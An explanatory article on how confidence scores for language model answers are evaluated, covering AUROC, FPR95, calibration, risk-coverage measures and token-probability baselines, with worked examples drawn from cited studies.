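# How Confidence Scores for Language Model Answers Are Tested, and Why Token Probabilities Often Fail the Test

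## What a confidence score is asked to predict

A language model, a neural network that generates text, often writes wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so a user who cannot check an answer needs another way to judge whether to rely on it. A confidence estimator gives each answer a number, the confidence score, which should be higher when the answer is correct. Some papers instead use uncertainty scores, which should be higher when the answer is wrong, and reversing the sign converts one into the other. Researchers commonly compare estimators by two measures. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. The false-positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95) is the share of wrong answers that pass a threshold set to accept 95% of the correct ones.

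The confidence scores that take the least computation use probabilities the model already computes as it generates the answer. On multi-step reasoning problems, these scores often do poorly at separating right answers from wrong ones, and researchers disagree about why.

### The task

*Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-Free LLM Self-Evaluation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the task formally. A model f receives a question x and returns an answer ŷ. An estimator S then computes a score s = S(x, ŷ, f) without access to the true answer y. The answer is accepted if s is greater than a threshold γ and rejected otherwise.

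One of their examples comes from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps. Ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and their owner eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. Meta's Llama3-8B-Instruct subtracted the seven eggs in numbered steps, multiplied the remaining nine by $2 and answered 18. A program compares that 18 with the reference answer and records a 1 for correct. If the model had left out the baking and answered 26, the program would have recorded a 0. The estimator has to score the answer without access to this mark.

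This kind of exact matching checks only the last line, so a faulty derivation that happens to reach 18 also scores 1. For open-ended answers, researchers often use a second language model to judge correctness. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a survey by Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), points out that papers apply different marking rules and then compare their results as though "correct" meant the same thing in each.

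### How a model generates an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token the network computes a vector and updates it layer by layer; the vector after a given layer is the token's hidden state. At the last position in the text, a matrix converts the final hidden state into one number for every entry in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits, and they can take any value. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

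p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and the probabilities together form the next-token distribution. If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Raising the first logit from 2 to 4 raises its token's probability to 94%. Because the exponential grows fast, modest differences between logits can produce a distribution that looks very confident.

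A decoding rule then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, while sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs. The chosen token is added to the text and the network runs again, until the answer is complete. Generating a 200-token answer therefore produces 200 next-token distributions.

On problems like the one about duck eggs, most of those tokens belong to the chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model produces before its final answer. Developers train reasoning models, usually by reinforcement learning, to generate a long chain of thought before answering.

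### Three things that go by the name of confidence

The literature uses "confidence" for at least three quantities, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the question and the tokens before it. By itself, this probability is weak evidence of whether the text is true. If every token in a 200-token answer has a probability of 95%, the whole text has a probability of about 1 in 28,500, even if every statement in it is correct. The probability also depends on wording. In an example from the survey by Liang and colleagues, "10 cents" and "$0.10" are different strings with the same meaning. If a model would generate the first with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.4, their shared meaning has probability 0.9, higher than that of either string.

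In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) distinguish the probability that a claim is true from the probability that a model generates it. Their generation distribution describes how often each meaning appears in answers sampled from the model, and its randomness comes from the decoding procedure. Their credence is the probability that an answer is correct given the information available to the model, so its uncertainty is about the facts. A model trained on many repetitions of a common mistake could generate that mistake nearly every time. Treating the two distributions as equal requires an assumption that Matta and colleagues call sampling faithfulness, which methods based on agreement between samples usually make implicitly. They also leave open whether a model has anything that behaves like a coherent credence.

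Finally, a score may simply rank answers. The estimator that Wang and colleagues propose measures how far and in what direction hidden states move from layer to layer. A higher value is supposed to mean that the answer is more likely to be right. A value of 0.3 does not mean a 30% chance of being right, but this doesn't matter in a test that only checks ranking.

### Ranking against calibration

A confidence score is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed accuracy, so about 80% of the answers that receive 0.8 should be correct. Ranking, which many papers call discrimination, only requires correct answers to score higher than wrong ones. A score can have either property without the other.

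| Answer | Mark | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 2 | correct | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 3 | wrong | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 4 | wrong | 0.96 | 0.50 |

Score A ranks the answers perfectly, since any threshold between 0.97 and 0.98 accepts both correct answers and rejects both wrong ones. But its values are very inaccurate as probabilities, averaging 0.975 when only half the answers are correct. Score B matches the accuracy exactly but doesn't help find the errors.

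The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the N answers into bins by score and averages the gap in each bin, weighting by the number of answers n_b that the bin holds:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |share correct in b − mean score in b|

With ten bins of equal width, Score A has an ECE of 0.475 and Score B has an ECE of 0. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result in a simulation of 100,000 questions with ten answers each. An estimator that always returned 0.5 had an ECE of 0.00 and a chance-level AUROC of 0.50.

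The opposite case occurs in real classifiers. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and used the probability of the predicted digit as its confidence. The network misclassified 1.69% of test images, and the score ranked correct predictions above errors with an AUROC of 97%. Yet the average probability on the errors was 86%, so anyone who read the probabilities as the chance of being right would have trusted most of the errors.

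The two faults also differ in how easy they are to repair. Platt scaling, a standard correction, rescales scores using two numbers fitted on answers whose correctness is known. As long as the rescaling is increasing, it can bring Score A much closer to the observed accuracy without changing the order of the answers, so the AUROC stays the same. No increasing function can make Score B rank the answers, because it gives them all the same score. This is a good reason to test ranking first when checking whether a score holds any information about correctness.

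Such a repair is limited because, as Matta and colleagues stress, calibration depends on the set of questions as well as the score. A score may be well calibrated on a benchmark as a whole but far off on one topic or level of difficulty within it. Better calibration also doesn't reliably come with a better ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) compared more than ten methods on 347,496 reasoning traces from six models. Classifiers that use the text of the trace ranked answers best, with an AUROC of 0.672, but the lowest calibration error, an ECE of 0.148, came from methods that model the structure of the trace.

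### What an estimator needs

Surveys divide estimators into five or six families. For someone choosing among them, the practical difference is what each one requires.

| Source of the score | Answers needed per question | Works if the provider returns only text? |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token probabilities | one | no |
| Hidden states | one | no |
| Agreement among sampled answers | several | yes |
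| The model's own statement | one | yes |
| A classifier trained on marked answers | usually one | depends on what the classifier reads |

A method can use labelled data at almost any point in computing a confidence score. A probe is a small classifier, often linear, trained on hidden states to predict the mark. Other classifiers read only the question and the answer, so they can work with a model whose internals are private. Wang and colleagues exclude trained classifiers from their version of the task because marks are costly to collect and a classifier trained on one kind of question may fail on another.

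A model's stated confidence also takes several forms. A prompt can ask for a number, or a second model can rate hedging words such as "probably" in the answer. P(True), a method from Saurav Kadavath and colleagues, shows the model its answer, asks whether it is true or false, and uses the probability of the token "True" as the score. Although this method questions the model, it still depends on token probabilities.

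Hidden states are unavailable for a closed model, whose weights the developer keeps private, but some closed models do provide token probabilities. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) classify token probabilities as unavailable for black-box models, yet include them in a comparison of black-box methods across 80 models. They can do so because some models are "gray-box", meaning that the provider returns probabilities for the generated tokens but nothing else from inside the network. Those probabilities are enough for a score based only on the generated tokens, but a score that needs the entire next-token distribution would have to use whichever alternative tokens the provider lists.

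Sampling several answers requires no special access, but it multiplies the computation needed. Khanmohammadi and colleagues judge this impractical for reasoning models, where a single answer can run to thousands of tokens. Tao and colleagues also object that disagreement among samples describes the model's uncertainty about the question, whereas the user wants to know about the specific answer they received.

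### Where the test came from

The standard test is older than language models that answer questions in prose. In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel asked whether a classifier's own probabilities could reveal its mistakes. Their score was the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability of the class the network predicts. They tested how well it identified misclassified examples and inputs from a different source than the training data, such as photographs given to a digit classifier. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" for the second task.

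The paper uses AUROC because plain accuracy misleads when errors are rare. If a classifier is wrong 2% of the time, a detector that never flags an error is still right 98% of the time. In detecting misclassified images, the baseline reached an AUROC of 93% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 87% on the harder CIFAR-100. It reached 82% on film reviews classified as positive or negative. All three scores are well above chance, but the paper also reports that a digit classifier assigned 91% probability to its prediction when given random noise.

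The next well-known paper on the second problem used the false-positive rate at 95% recall as a main measure. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) presented a detector named ODIN, which divides the logits by a constant before the softmax and slightly alters the input image to push the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images further apart. Familiar images were the positive class. With a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the baseline also accepted 34.7% of images from another collection, while ODIN accepted 4.3%. AUROC on the same data rose only from 95.3% to 99.1%, so the improvement looked much larger on the newer measure.

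Researchers later applied both the score and the measures to language models. Wang and colleagues trace the use of perplexity, a score computed from token probabilities, to work on GPT-3 by Chenglei Si and colleagues in 2022. In their own tests, Wang and colleagues average the maximum softmax probability over an answer's tokens, treat correct answers as the positive class, and report AUROC and FPR95 on six sets of questions.

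The analogy with image classifiers is looser than the shared vocabulary suggests. An image classifier produces one distribution over the possible answers, and its maximum is the probability of the prediction being judged. A language model produces a distribution over next tokens at each step, and none of these need be a distribution over answers to the question. The cases to be rejected also differ. In the ODIN experiments they were images from other collections or pure noise, and Liang and colleagues found detection harder when these were more similar to the images the classifier was meant to accept. A language model's right and wrong answers come from the same model responding to the same kind of question, often in nearly the same words. The 4.3% that ODIN achieved is therefore a poor guide to what an estimator of answer correctness should reach.

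### What the scores are for

The simplest use of a confidence score is abstention, in which the system withholds any answer whose score falls below a threshold. *LProp* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language model agents, tests this directly by discarding the 30% of answers with the highest estimated risk and measuring accuracy on the remaining 70%. The result depends only on how the scores rank the answers.

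A system can instead pass doubtful answers to a person, or to a stronger and more expensive model. Khanmohammadi and colleagues have medicine, finance and law in mind, where someone has to review every output if there is no trustworthy score, and long reasoning traces make each review slow. Ranking is enough if the reviewer has a fixed number of hours and starts with the lowest scores. Calibration matters when the decision depends on costs, because the score then has to be readable as a probability. For example, if a review costs $2, an undetected error costs $20, and review reliably catches errors, then reviewing an answer saves money on average whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 10%.

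A system can also use confidence scores to choose among several candidate answers to one question, or to weight their votes. A score that tracks only how hard the question is might work well for deciding when to abstain, but it would give every candidate the same number.

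## AUROC and the false-positive rate at 95% recall

Both measures treat an answer as accepted if its confidence score is at or above a threshold. Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of correct answers accepted, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers accepted. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate, but when the confidence scores are good, recall rises much faster than the false-positive rate.

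The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. It begins at the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that the system rejects everything, and ends at the top right, where the system accepts everything. If a score is unrelated to correctness, the system accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, and the curve follows the diagonal. A perfect score ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, so its curve runs straight up the left edge and then across the top. AUROC is the area under this curve. FPR95 is the false-positive rate at which the curve first reaches 95% recall.

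### A worked example

Suppose a model's four correct answers score 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, and its three wrong answers score 0.92, 0.85 and 0.50. Setting the threshold to each score in turn gives the points of the ROC curve.

| Threshold | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| 0.92 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 3 |
| 0.90 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 3 |
| 0.85 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 3 |
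| 0.80 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 3 |
| 0.60 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 3 |
| 0.50 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 3 |

The curve moves up by a quarter for each correct answer and to the right by a third for each wrong one. The area under it consists of three strips, each a third wide, with heights of 1/4, 2/4 and 4/4. Their areas add up to 7/12, or about 0.58.

Counting pairs gives the same number. Four correct and three wrong answers make 12 pairs. The answer at 0.95 outscores all three wrong ones, the answer at 0.90 outscores two, and the remaining two outscore one each, for a total of 7 out of 12. The two methods agree because the height of each strip is the share of correct answers that outscore one particular wrong answer. For m correct answers with scores c_i and n wrong answers with scores w_j, the general formula is

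AUROC = (1 / mn) × Σ_i Σ_j h(c_i, w_j)

where h is 1 if c_i is greater than w_j, ½ if they tie, and 0 otherwise. In most tests the two answers in a pair respond to different questions, so a score can do well partly by recognising easy questions.

Computing FPR95 takes three steps:

1. Sort the correct answers from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Go down the list until it includes at least 95% of them, and take the last score reached as the threshold.
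3. Count the wrong answers that score at or above the threshold, and divide by the number of wrong answers.

In the example, keeping three of the four correct answers gives only 75% recall, so the threshold must drop to 0.60 to keep all four. Two of the three wrong answers, at 0.92 and 0.85, also pass, so FPR95 is 2/3, or 67%.

If the 0.60 score is lowered to 0.45 and the other scores stay the same, that correct answer no longer outscores the wrong one at 0.50. AUROC loses one pair and falls to 6/12, which is chance. The threshold for FPR95 drops to 0.45, so all three wrong answers pass and FPR95 rises to 100%, its worst possible value.

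FPR95 changed so much because it depends on the least confident correct answers. With 1,000 correct answers, the threshold is the 950th highest score among them. The order of the 949 above it or the 50 below it makes no difference. AUROC compares every correct answer with every incorrect one, so no single answer has much effect in a large test.

The dependence on one score is a particular problem for estimators that produce only a few distinct values, such as the share of five sampled answers that agree. Suppose 94 of 100 correct answers score 1.0 and the other six score 0.8, while 50 of 100 wrong answers score 1.0, 30 score 0.8 and the rest score lower. Reaching 95% recall requires a threshold of 0.8, so FPR95 is 80%. If one of those six correct answers had scored 1.0 instead, the threshold would be 1.0 and FPR95 would be 50%, but AUROC would rise only from 0.726 to 0.730.

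### How the two measures usually move together

A simple model shows what values to expect. Suppose the scores of wrong answers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of correct answers follow the same distribution shifted up by d. The difference between a random correct score and a random wrong one then has mean d and standard deviation √2. Writing Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the probability that this difference is positive is

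AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

To keep 95% of the correct answers, the threshold must lie 1.645 standard deviations below their mean, at d − 1.645. The share of wrong answers above that point is

FPR95 = Φ(1.645 − d)

| AUROC | Shift d | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 95% |
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 90% |
| 0.65 | 0.54 | 86% |
| 0.75 | 0.95 | 76% |
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 43% |
| 0.95 | 2.33 | 25% |
| 0.99 | 3.29 | 5% |

As AUROC rises, FPR95 falls slowly at first and then quickly. Raising AUROC from 0.60 to 0.65 lowers FPR95 by only four percentage points, while raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 lowers FPR95 by 20. This is why ODIN's advantage over the baseline in detecting unfamiliar images looked so much larger in FPR95 than in AUROC. It also means that a score with an AUROC of about 0.7 should be expected to accept most of the errors, so an FPR95 of around 80% isn't a sign of a separate failure.

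Real scores for language model answers come fairly close to this relation. In tests by Wang and colleagues, maximum probability had an average AUROC of 0.545 and an average FPR95 of 93.0% on a knowledge benchmark, where the formula gives 93%. On mathematics, its AUROC averaged 0.650 and its FPR95 averaged 81.4%, somewhat below the predicted 86%. Their own hidden-state score had an average AUROC of 0.752 and an average FPR95 of 72.6%, compared with a predicted 75%.

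Hendrycks and Gimpel rate AUROC values on a scale they call debatable and imprecise: 0.9 and above is excellent, 0.8 to 0.9 is good, 0.7 to 0.8 is fair, 0.6 to 0.7 is poor, and anything lower is a failure. On that scale, maximum probability rates as poor on the mathematics questions and as a failure on the knowledge questions.

### When they disagree

Real scores need not follow two normal curves of equal width. Without that assumption, an FPR95 of f only limits AUROC to between 0.95(1 − f) and 1 − 0.05f, so an FPR95 of 80% is compatible with any AUROC from 0.19 to 0.96. AUROC is near the upper end when almost 95% of the correct answers score higher than every wrong one, but the rest score so low that the threshold has to drop below most of the wrong answers to reach 95% recall.

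Something like this happened in the ODIN experiments by Liang and colleagues. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-100 photographs and tested how well its maximum softmax probability separated these from other images. The score had an AUROC of 81.8% and an FPR95 of 95.4% against pure Gaussian noise. It had an AUROC of 70.4% and an FPR95 of 82.2% against shrunken photographs from another collection. The noise was therefore easier to detect than the shrunken photographs by AUROC, but harder by FPR95.

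*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) contains an even more extreme pair of results. It compares detectors with and without Outlier Exposure, which is extra training on a large collection of unrelated examples. One detector is a network that estimates how probable an image is and flags improbable images as anomalies. Anomalies are the positive class here, so FPR95 is the share of ordinary images flagged when the threshold catches 95% of the anomalies. Before the extra training, the detector's AUROC on one kind of random noise was 44.2%, worse than the 50% expected by chance, but its FPR95 was 61.4%, far better than the 95% expected by chance. On images of textures, its AUROC was better than chance at 69.4%, but its FPR95 was slightly worse than chance at 96.8%.

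The shape of the score distributions explains both results. If every noise image had the same score, and 44% of ordinary images scored below it, AUROC would be 44% and FPR95 would be 56%, close to the observed values. A threshold just below the noise score would catch all the noise and correctly pass that 44%, but it would also flag the other 56%. With the textures, most anomalies score high, but at least 5% score lower than nearly every ordinary image.

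For language models the disagreements are smaller, but still large enough to change which method does better. On mathematics questions answered by Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B, one version of Wang and colleagues' hidden-state score had an AUROC of 0.772, compared with 0.723 for the entropy of the next-token distribution, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. But entropy had the better FPR95, at 74.0% against 78.4%. Wang and colleagues suggest that such cases arise because their method may focus more on correct answers. Based on the ROC curve, a more specific explanation is that the hidden-state score ranks most pairs better but gives a small group of correct answers very low scores.

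A similar reversal appears in *Circe*, by Miao, Li and colleagues (2026), which proposes another score based on a model's internal computation and still reports both AUROC and FPR95. Two of its comparison methods generate several answers per question. One slightly alters the prompt and measures how similar the resulting answers are, and the other averages token-level uncertainty over the answers. Across five models on mathematics, the prompt-altering method has a higher AUROC (0.671 against 0.667) but a worse FPR95 (82.6% against 77.8%).

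When two ROC curves cross, neither method is better at every threshold. FPR95 is informative for a system that rejects only a few answers, because such a system operates near the top of the curve. If a system accepts only its most confident answers, it operates near the left edge, where a method that has a worse FPR95 may be the right choice.

### What FPR95 means for accuracy

Suppose a model gives 600 right answers and 400 wrong ones, and a score has an FPR95 of 80%. At the threshold that accepts 95% of the right answers, the system accepts 570 right answers and 320 wrong ones. Accuracy among the 890 accepted answers is 64%, up from 60% with no filter. Of the 110 rejected answers, 80 were wrong, but the filter rejects too few answers to improve accuracy much.

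The calculation is easier in odds. The odds that an accepted answer is right are the original odds multiplied by 0.95 / FPR95. In the example, the original odds are 600 to 400, or 1.5, and the multiplier is 0.95 / 0.80 = 1.19. The new odds are 1.78, which is a probability of 64%.

The same formula gives the FPR95 needed to reach a target accuracy. Raising accuracy from 60% to 90% while keeping 95% of the right answers requires odds of 9 to 1, which means an FPR95 of about 16%. Under the normal model, that corresponds to an AUROC of 0.97. The highest AUROC in Wang and colleagues' mathematics results is 0.84, for their hidden-state score on a 72-billion-parameter model. None of the scores they tested on mathematics comes near this target at 95% recall.

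The benefit also depends on the model's initial accuracy. With an FPR95 of 80%, accepting only answers above the threshold raises accuracy from 90% to 91%, or from 20% to 23%. FPR95 doesn't measure initial accuracy, so anyone calculating the accuracy of accepted answers needs to know both.

### What leaves the measures unchanged

FPR95, like AUROC, does not change under any strictly increasing transformation of a score. Miao and colleagues convert the mean negative log-likelihood L of an answer's tokens into a confidence of 1 / (1 + L). On its own, this confidence has the same AUROC and FPR95 as −L. The conversion matters only because they then blend the result with other scores.

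Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant before the softmax, can change how answers rank against each other. The change in each token's probability depends on the competing logits, so the average over tokens can shift more for one answer than for another. The effect may be small in practice. In Wang and colleagues' mathematics results, temperature scaling changed the average AUROC of maximum probability from 0.650 to 0.649 and its FPR95 from 81.4% to 82.9%.

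Both measures are also independent of the base rate, since recall is calculated only from correct answers and the false-positive rate only from wrong ones. If a test set contained every wrong answer twice, AUROC and FPR95 would stay the same. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) lists this as a desirable property of AUROC, but Hendrycks and Gimpel consider AUROC less than ideal when one class is much more common than the other. Independence from the base rate helps when comparing results across sets of questions, but it also means that neither measure shows what proportion of the accepted answers will be wrong.

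Wang and colleagues recommend AUROC for comparisons between subjects because they consider it less sensitive to the ratio of right to wrong answers than their other two measures, the area under the precision-recall curve and FPR95. They are right about the precision-recall curve, but FPR95 is as independent of the ratio as AUROC. Having few correct answers does make FPR95 noisier.

This independence holds only if the scores within each class keep the same distribution, and in practice they often don't. A more accurate model makes different mistakes, which may be harder to detect. In the seven-answer example, a better model might correct the wrong answer that scored 0.50, giving a right answer that scores 0.99. Accuracy would rise from 4/7 to 5/7, but AUROC would fall from 0.58 to 0.50 because the correction removed the only error with a low score.

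For this reason, *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) warns against using these measures to compare different models directly. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) extends the warning to scores computed from one model. One common score for image classifiers averages the probabilities from several runs, each with random parts of the network switched off. If the average also determines the predicted class, the set of errors changes too. A comparison with ordinary maximum probability then depends on how hard each set of errors is to detect, as well as on the quality of the scores. Estimators for language models avoid this problem as long as they all score the same answers.

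### Scores that rank backwards

An AUROC below 0.5 means wrong answers tend to score higher than correct ones. Reversing the sign of the score turns an AUROC of A into 1 − A, so a score with an AUROC of 0.2 is as informative about correctness as one with an AUROC of 0.8. A value slightly below 0.5 may be due to sampling error.

Some scores rank wrong answers above correct ones much more often than the reverse. In Miao and colleagues' results on mathematics, a score based on the model's judgment of its own answer had an AUROC of 0.30 for the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-14B. Reversing the score would give 0.70, better than the 0.62 of maximum probability. But for a 7-billion-parameter model from an earlier generation of the same family, the same score had an AUROC of 0.56, so reversing it would have made it worse than chance. Choosing the direction separately for each model requires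 answers already known to be correct or incorrect, so an estimator that does this is no longer label-free.

### Which class is positive

Treating correct answers as the positive class is a convention. One could instead treat wrong answers as positive and flag them by their low scores. AUROC would stay the same, because reversing the sign of every score ranks the wrong answer higher in exactly those pairs where the correct answer ranked higher before.

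When wrong answers are treated as the positive class, FPR95 becomes the share of correct answers that the system rejects when its threshold catches 95% of the wrong ones. In the seven-answer example, catching all three wrong answers means rejecting everything at or below 0.92, which includes three of the four correct answers. This reversed FPR95 is 75%, compared with 67% for the usual version. It stays at 75% when the correct answer at 0.60 drops to 0.45, the change that raised the usual FPR95 to 100%, because it depends on the most confident wrong answers instead of the least confident correct ones. The two versions are equal under the equal-variance normal model, so any gap between them comes from the shape of the distributions.

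Published papers follow both conventions. Liang and colleagues treat familiar images as positive, whereas *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* and *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* treat unfamiliar ones as positive. For classifier mistakes, *Average of Pruning* (2023) and *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) treat errors as negative, as Wang and colleagues do for language model answers. An FPR95 from a paper that treats errors as positive isn't comparable with one from a paper that treats them as negative, even though the name and the chance level of about 95% are the same.

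### Alternatives to AUROC and FPR95

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) averages it over all levels of recall. Unlike AUROC, AUPR depends heavily on the base rate, because a random score has an AUPR about equal to the share of positives. For Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier, the same ranking has an AUPR that rounds to 100% with correct predictions as the positive class (98% for a random score) and 48% with errors as the positive class (1.7% for a random score).

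This makes AUPR hard to compare across models. In Wang and colleagues' results, maximum probability had a higher AUPR for Llama3-70B on reading comprehension (0.97) than for Qwen2-7B on mathematics (0.74), but a lower AUROC (0.60 against 0.68). A score with an AUROC of 0.60 can reach an AUPR of 0.97 only if nearly all the answers are correct. The same problem arises when errors are the positive class. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) points out that AUPR can then rise either because detection has improved or because the classifier has become worse. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* adds that AUPR for errors is typically highest at the start of training, when the classifier makes the most mistakes.

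A risk-coverage curve describes the decision to abstain more directly. Coverage is the share of all answers that the system accepts, and risk is the error rate among the accepted answers. The area under the curve (AURC) averages that error rate over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. AURC depends on the model's accuracy as well as on how well the confidence scores rank its answers.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) objects that AURC gives too much weight to a few confident errors. If the highest-scoring answer is wrong, the error rate at the lowest coverage is 100%. The same error contributes 1/2 at the next level, then 1/3, and so on. Swapping it with a correct answer in second place reduces the sum of the error rates by 1, but swapping an error in tenth place with a correct answer in eleventh reduces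 the sum by only 1/10. Both swaps change AUROC by the same amount.

They show the effect on CIFAR-10 photographs. One of the two methods they compared had the more accurate classifier and the better ranking, but the other had the better AURC. The first method made 446 errors, and four very confident ones produced the main peaks in its risk curve. The images behind the most confident errors were ambiguous or incorrectly labelled, so a few bad labels may have decided the comparison.

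Their replacement, AUGRC, uses the probability that an answer is both wrong and accepted. Dividing by all the answers, and not only by the accepted ones, removes the extra weight on the top of the list. The area then has an exact relation to AUROC and accuracy a:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three of 13 confidence scores on five of six image datasets. If every estimator scores the same answers, the accuracy a in the formula is fixed, so AUGRC ranks the estimators in the same order as AUROC and adds nothing. It becomes useful when the choice of method also affects the answers.

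The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) removes most of the influence of accuracy. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024) computes it by rejecting the least confident answers step by step and plotting the average quality of those that remain. It compares the area A under this curve with the areas for random rejection and for an oracle that always rejects the worst answers first:

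PRR = (A_score − A_random) / (A_oracle − A_random)

Random rejection gives a PRR of 0 and the oracle gives 1. PRR can use graded measures of quality as well as right-or-wrong labels, so it suits tasks such as summarisation, where *Unconditional Truthfulness* (2024) uses it with graded measures. AUROC would require a cut-off between good and bad summaries.

When answers are marked right or wrong, the average quality of the remaining answers is one minus the risk. On a fixed set of answers, PRR is therefore a linear rescaling of AURC, and the objection about confident errors applies to it too. *ReDAct* (2026), a study of when a language model agent should hand a decision to a larger model, stops the calculation once it has rejected half the answers, on the grounds that excessive rejection artificially inflates the quality measures. Stopping there also leaves out the part of the curve where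 one confident error matters most.

In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested models that answer questions about images, with and without a chain of thought. On two benchmarks that require reasoning, the chain of thought improved the AUGRC of scores based on the answer's token probabilities but worsened their PRR. The scores ranked the answers less well, but accuracy rose enough to reduce the number of accepted errors. The change in AUGRC matters when choosing a complete system, while the change in PRR matters when choosing a confidence score.

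The seven answers from the worked example show how differently the measures respond to one change. In the table, AUPR is the mean of the precision values at each correct answer, and AURC and PRR average over the seven possible levels of coverage.

| Measure | What it measures | Original scores | After 0.60 drops to 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | How often a correct answer outscores a wrong one | 0.58 | 0.50 |
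| FPR95 | Share of wrong answers accepted when keeping 95% of correct ones | 67% | 100% |
| AUPR | Share of accepted answers that are correct, averaged over recall | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| AURC | Error rate among accepted answers, averaged over coverage | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| AUGRC | Share of all answers that are wrong and accepted, averaged over coverage | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| PRR | Gain over random rejection as a share of the largest possible gain | 0.25 | 0.17 |

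### Why 95%?

Measuring at 95% recall suits a system that should answer almost everything it can answer correctly. Users may abandon an assistant if they see it withhold one right answer in five, so the false positives that matter are those that remain at high recall. FPR95 also exposes failures that AUROC can hide by averaging over thresholds. An AUROC of 82% is misleadingly reassuring when the classifier accepts 95% of pure noise at this threshold.

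Another reason, given in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, is that a strict threshold makes differences between strong detectors clear. The normal model supports this, since raising AUROC from 0.98 to 0.99 halves FPR95 from 10% to 5%. But the argument is much weaker for the scores that researchers usually test on reasoning problems, where AUROC is between 0.55 and 0.75 and FPR95 changes slowly and stays close to its chance level. For its text experiments, the same paper reports the false-positive rate at 90% recall instead of 95%, so the exact recall level is a convention.

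Traub and colleagues argue that a single threshold is useful for communicating risk in a particular application but can mislead as a general test of a method. The sensible threshold depends on how much harm an error does relative to the benefit of a right answer. In the example of 600 right and 400 wrong answers, with an FPR95 of 80%, let each accepted right answer count as a gain of 1 and each accepted wrong one as a loss of c. Filtering at 95% recall then beats accepting everything if c is greater than 0.375, and beats rejecting everything if c is less than 1.78. In medicine or law, an undetected error may do far more harm than a right answer does good, in which case a system should use a much higher threshold or not answer at all.

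A score that looks useless at 95% recall may still help at a higher threshold. Under the normal model with an AUROC of 0.75 and a base rate of 60%, keeping 95% of the correct answers raises accuracy from 60% to only 65%. Keeping half of them raises it to 82%, though the system then answers only 37% of the questions. FPR95 doesn't measure performance at this second threshold. A risk-coverage curve shows both results, and someone who knows how serious errors are can use it to choose a threshold.

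A test sets the threshold for 95% recall using answers that have already been marked correct or incorrect. A deployed system doesn't have marks for its new answers, so it must use a threshold fitted on earlier ones. If the new questions are harder, or the model has changed, that threshold may keep 85% or 99% of the correct answers instead of 95%, and the false-positive rate may differ from the published one.

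## What maximum probability, perplexity and entropy compute

A token-level baseline reduces the next-token distribution at each step of an answer to one number, such as the largest probability, and then averages these numbers over the answer. Maximum probability, perplexity and entropy are the usual three baselines that new estimators have to beat. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026), which looks for factual errors in medical reasoning, uses all three for comparison and computes them separately for each reasoning step.

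### The three formulas

These definitions follow Wang and colleagues. For an answer of n tokens, let p_t(j) be the probability of vocabulary entry j at step t, and let m_t be the largest probability at that step.

Maximum probability = (1/n) Σ_t m_t

Perplexity = (1/n) Σ_t −log m_t

Entropy = (1/n) Σ_t Σ_j −p_t(j) log p_t(j)

The logarithms are natural, so entropy is measured in nats. Maximum probability is a confidence score, while perplexity and entropy are uncertainty scores.

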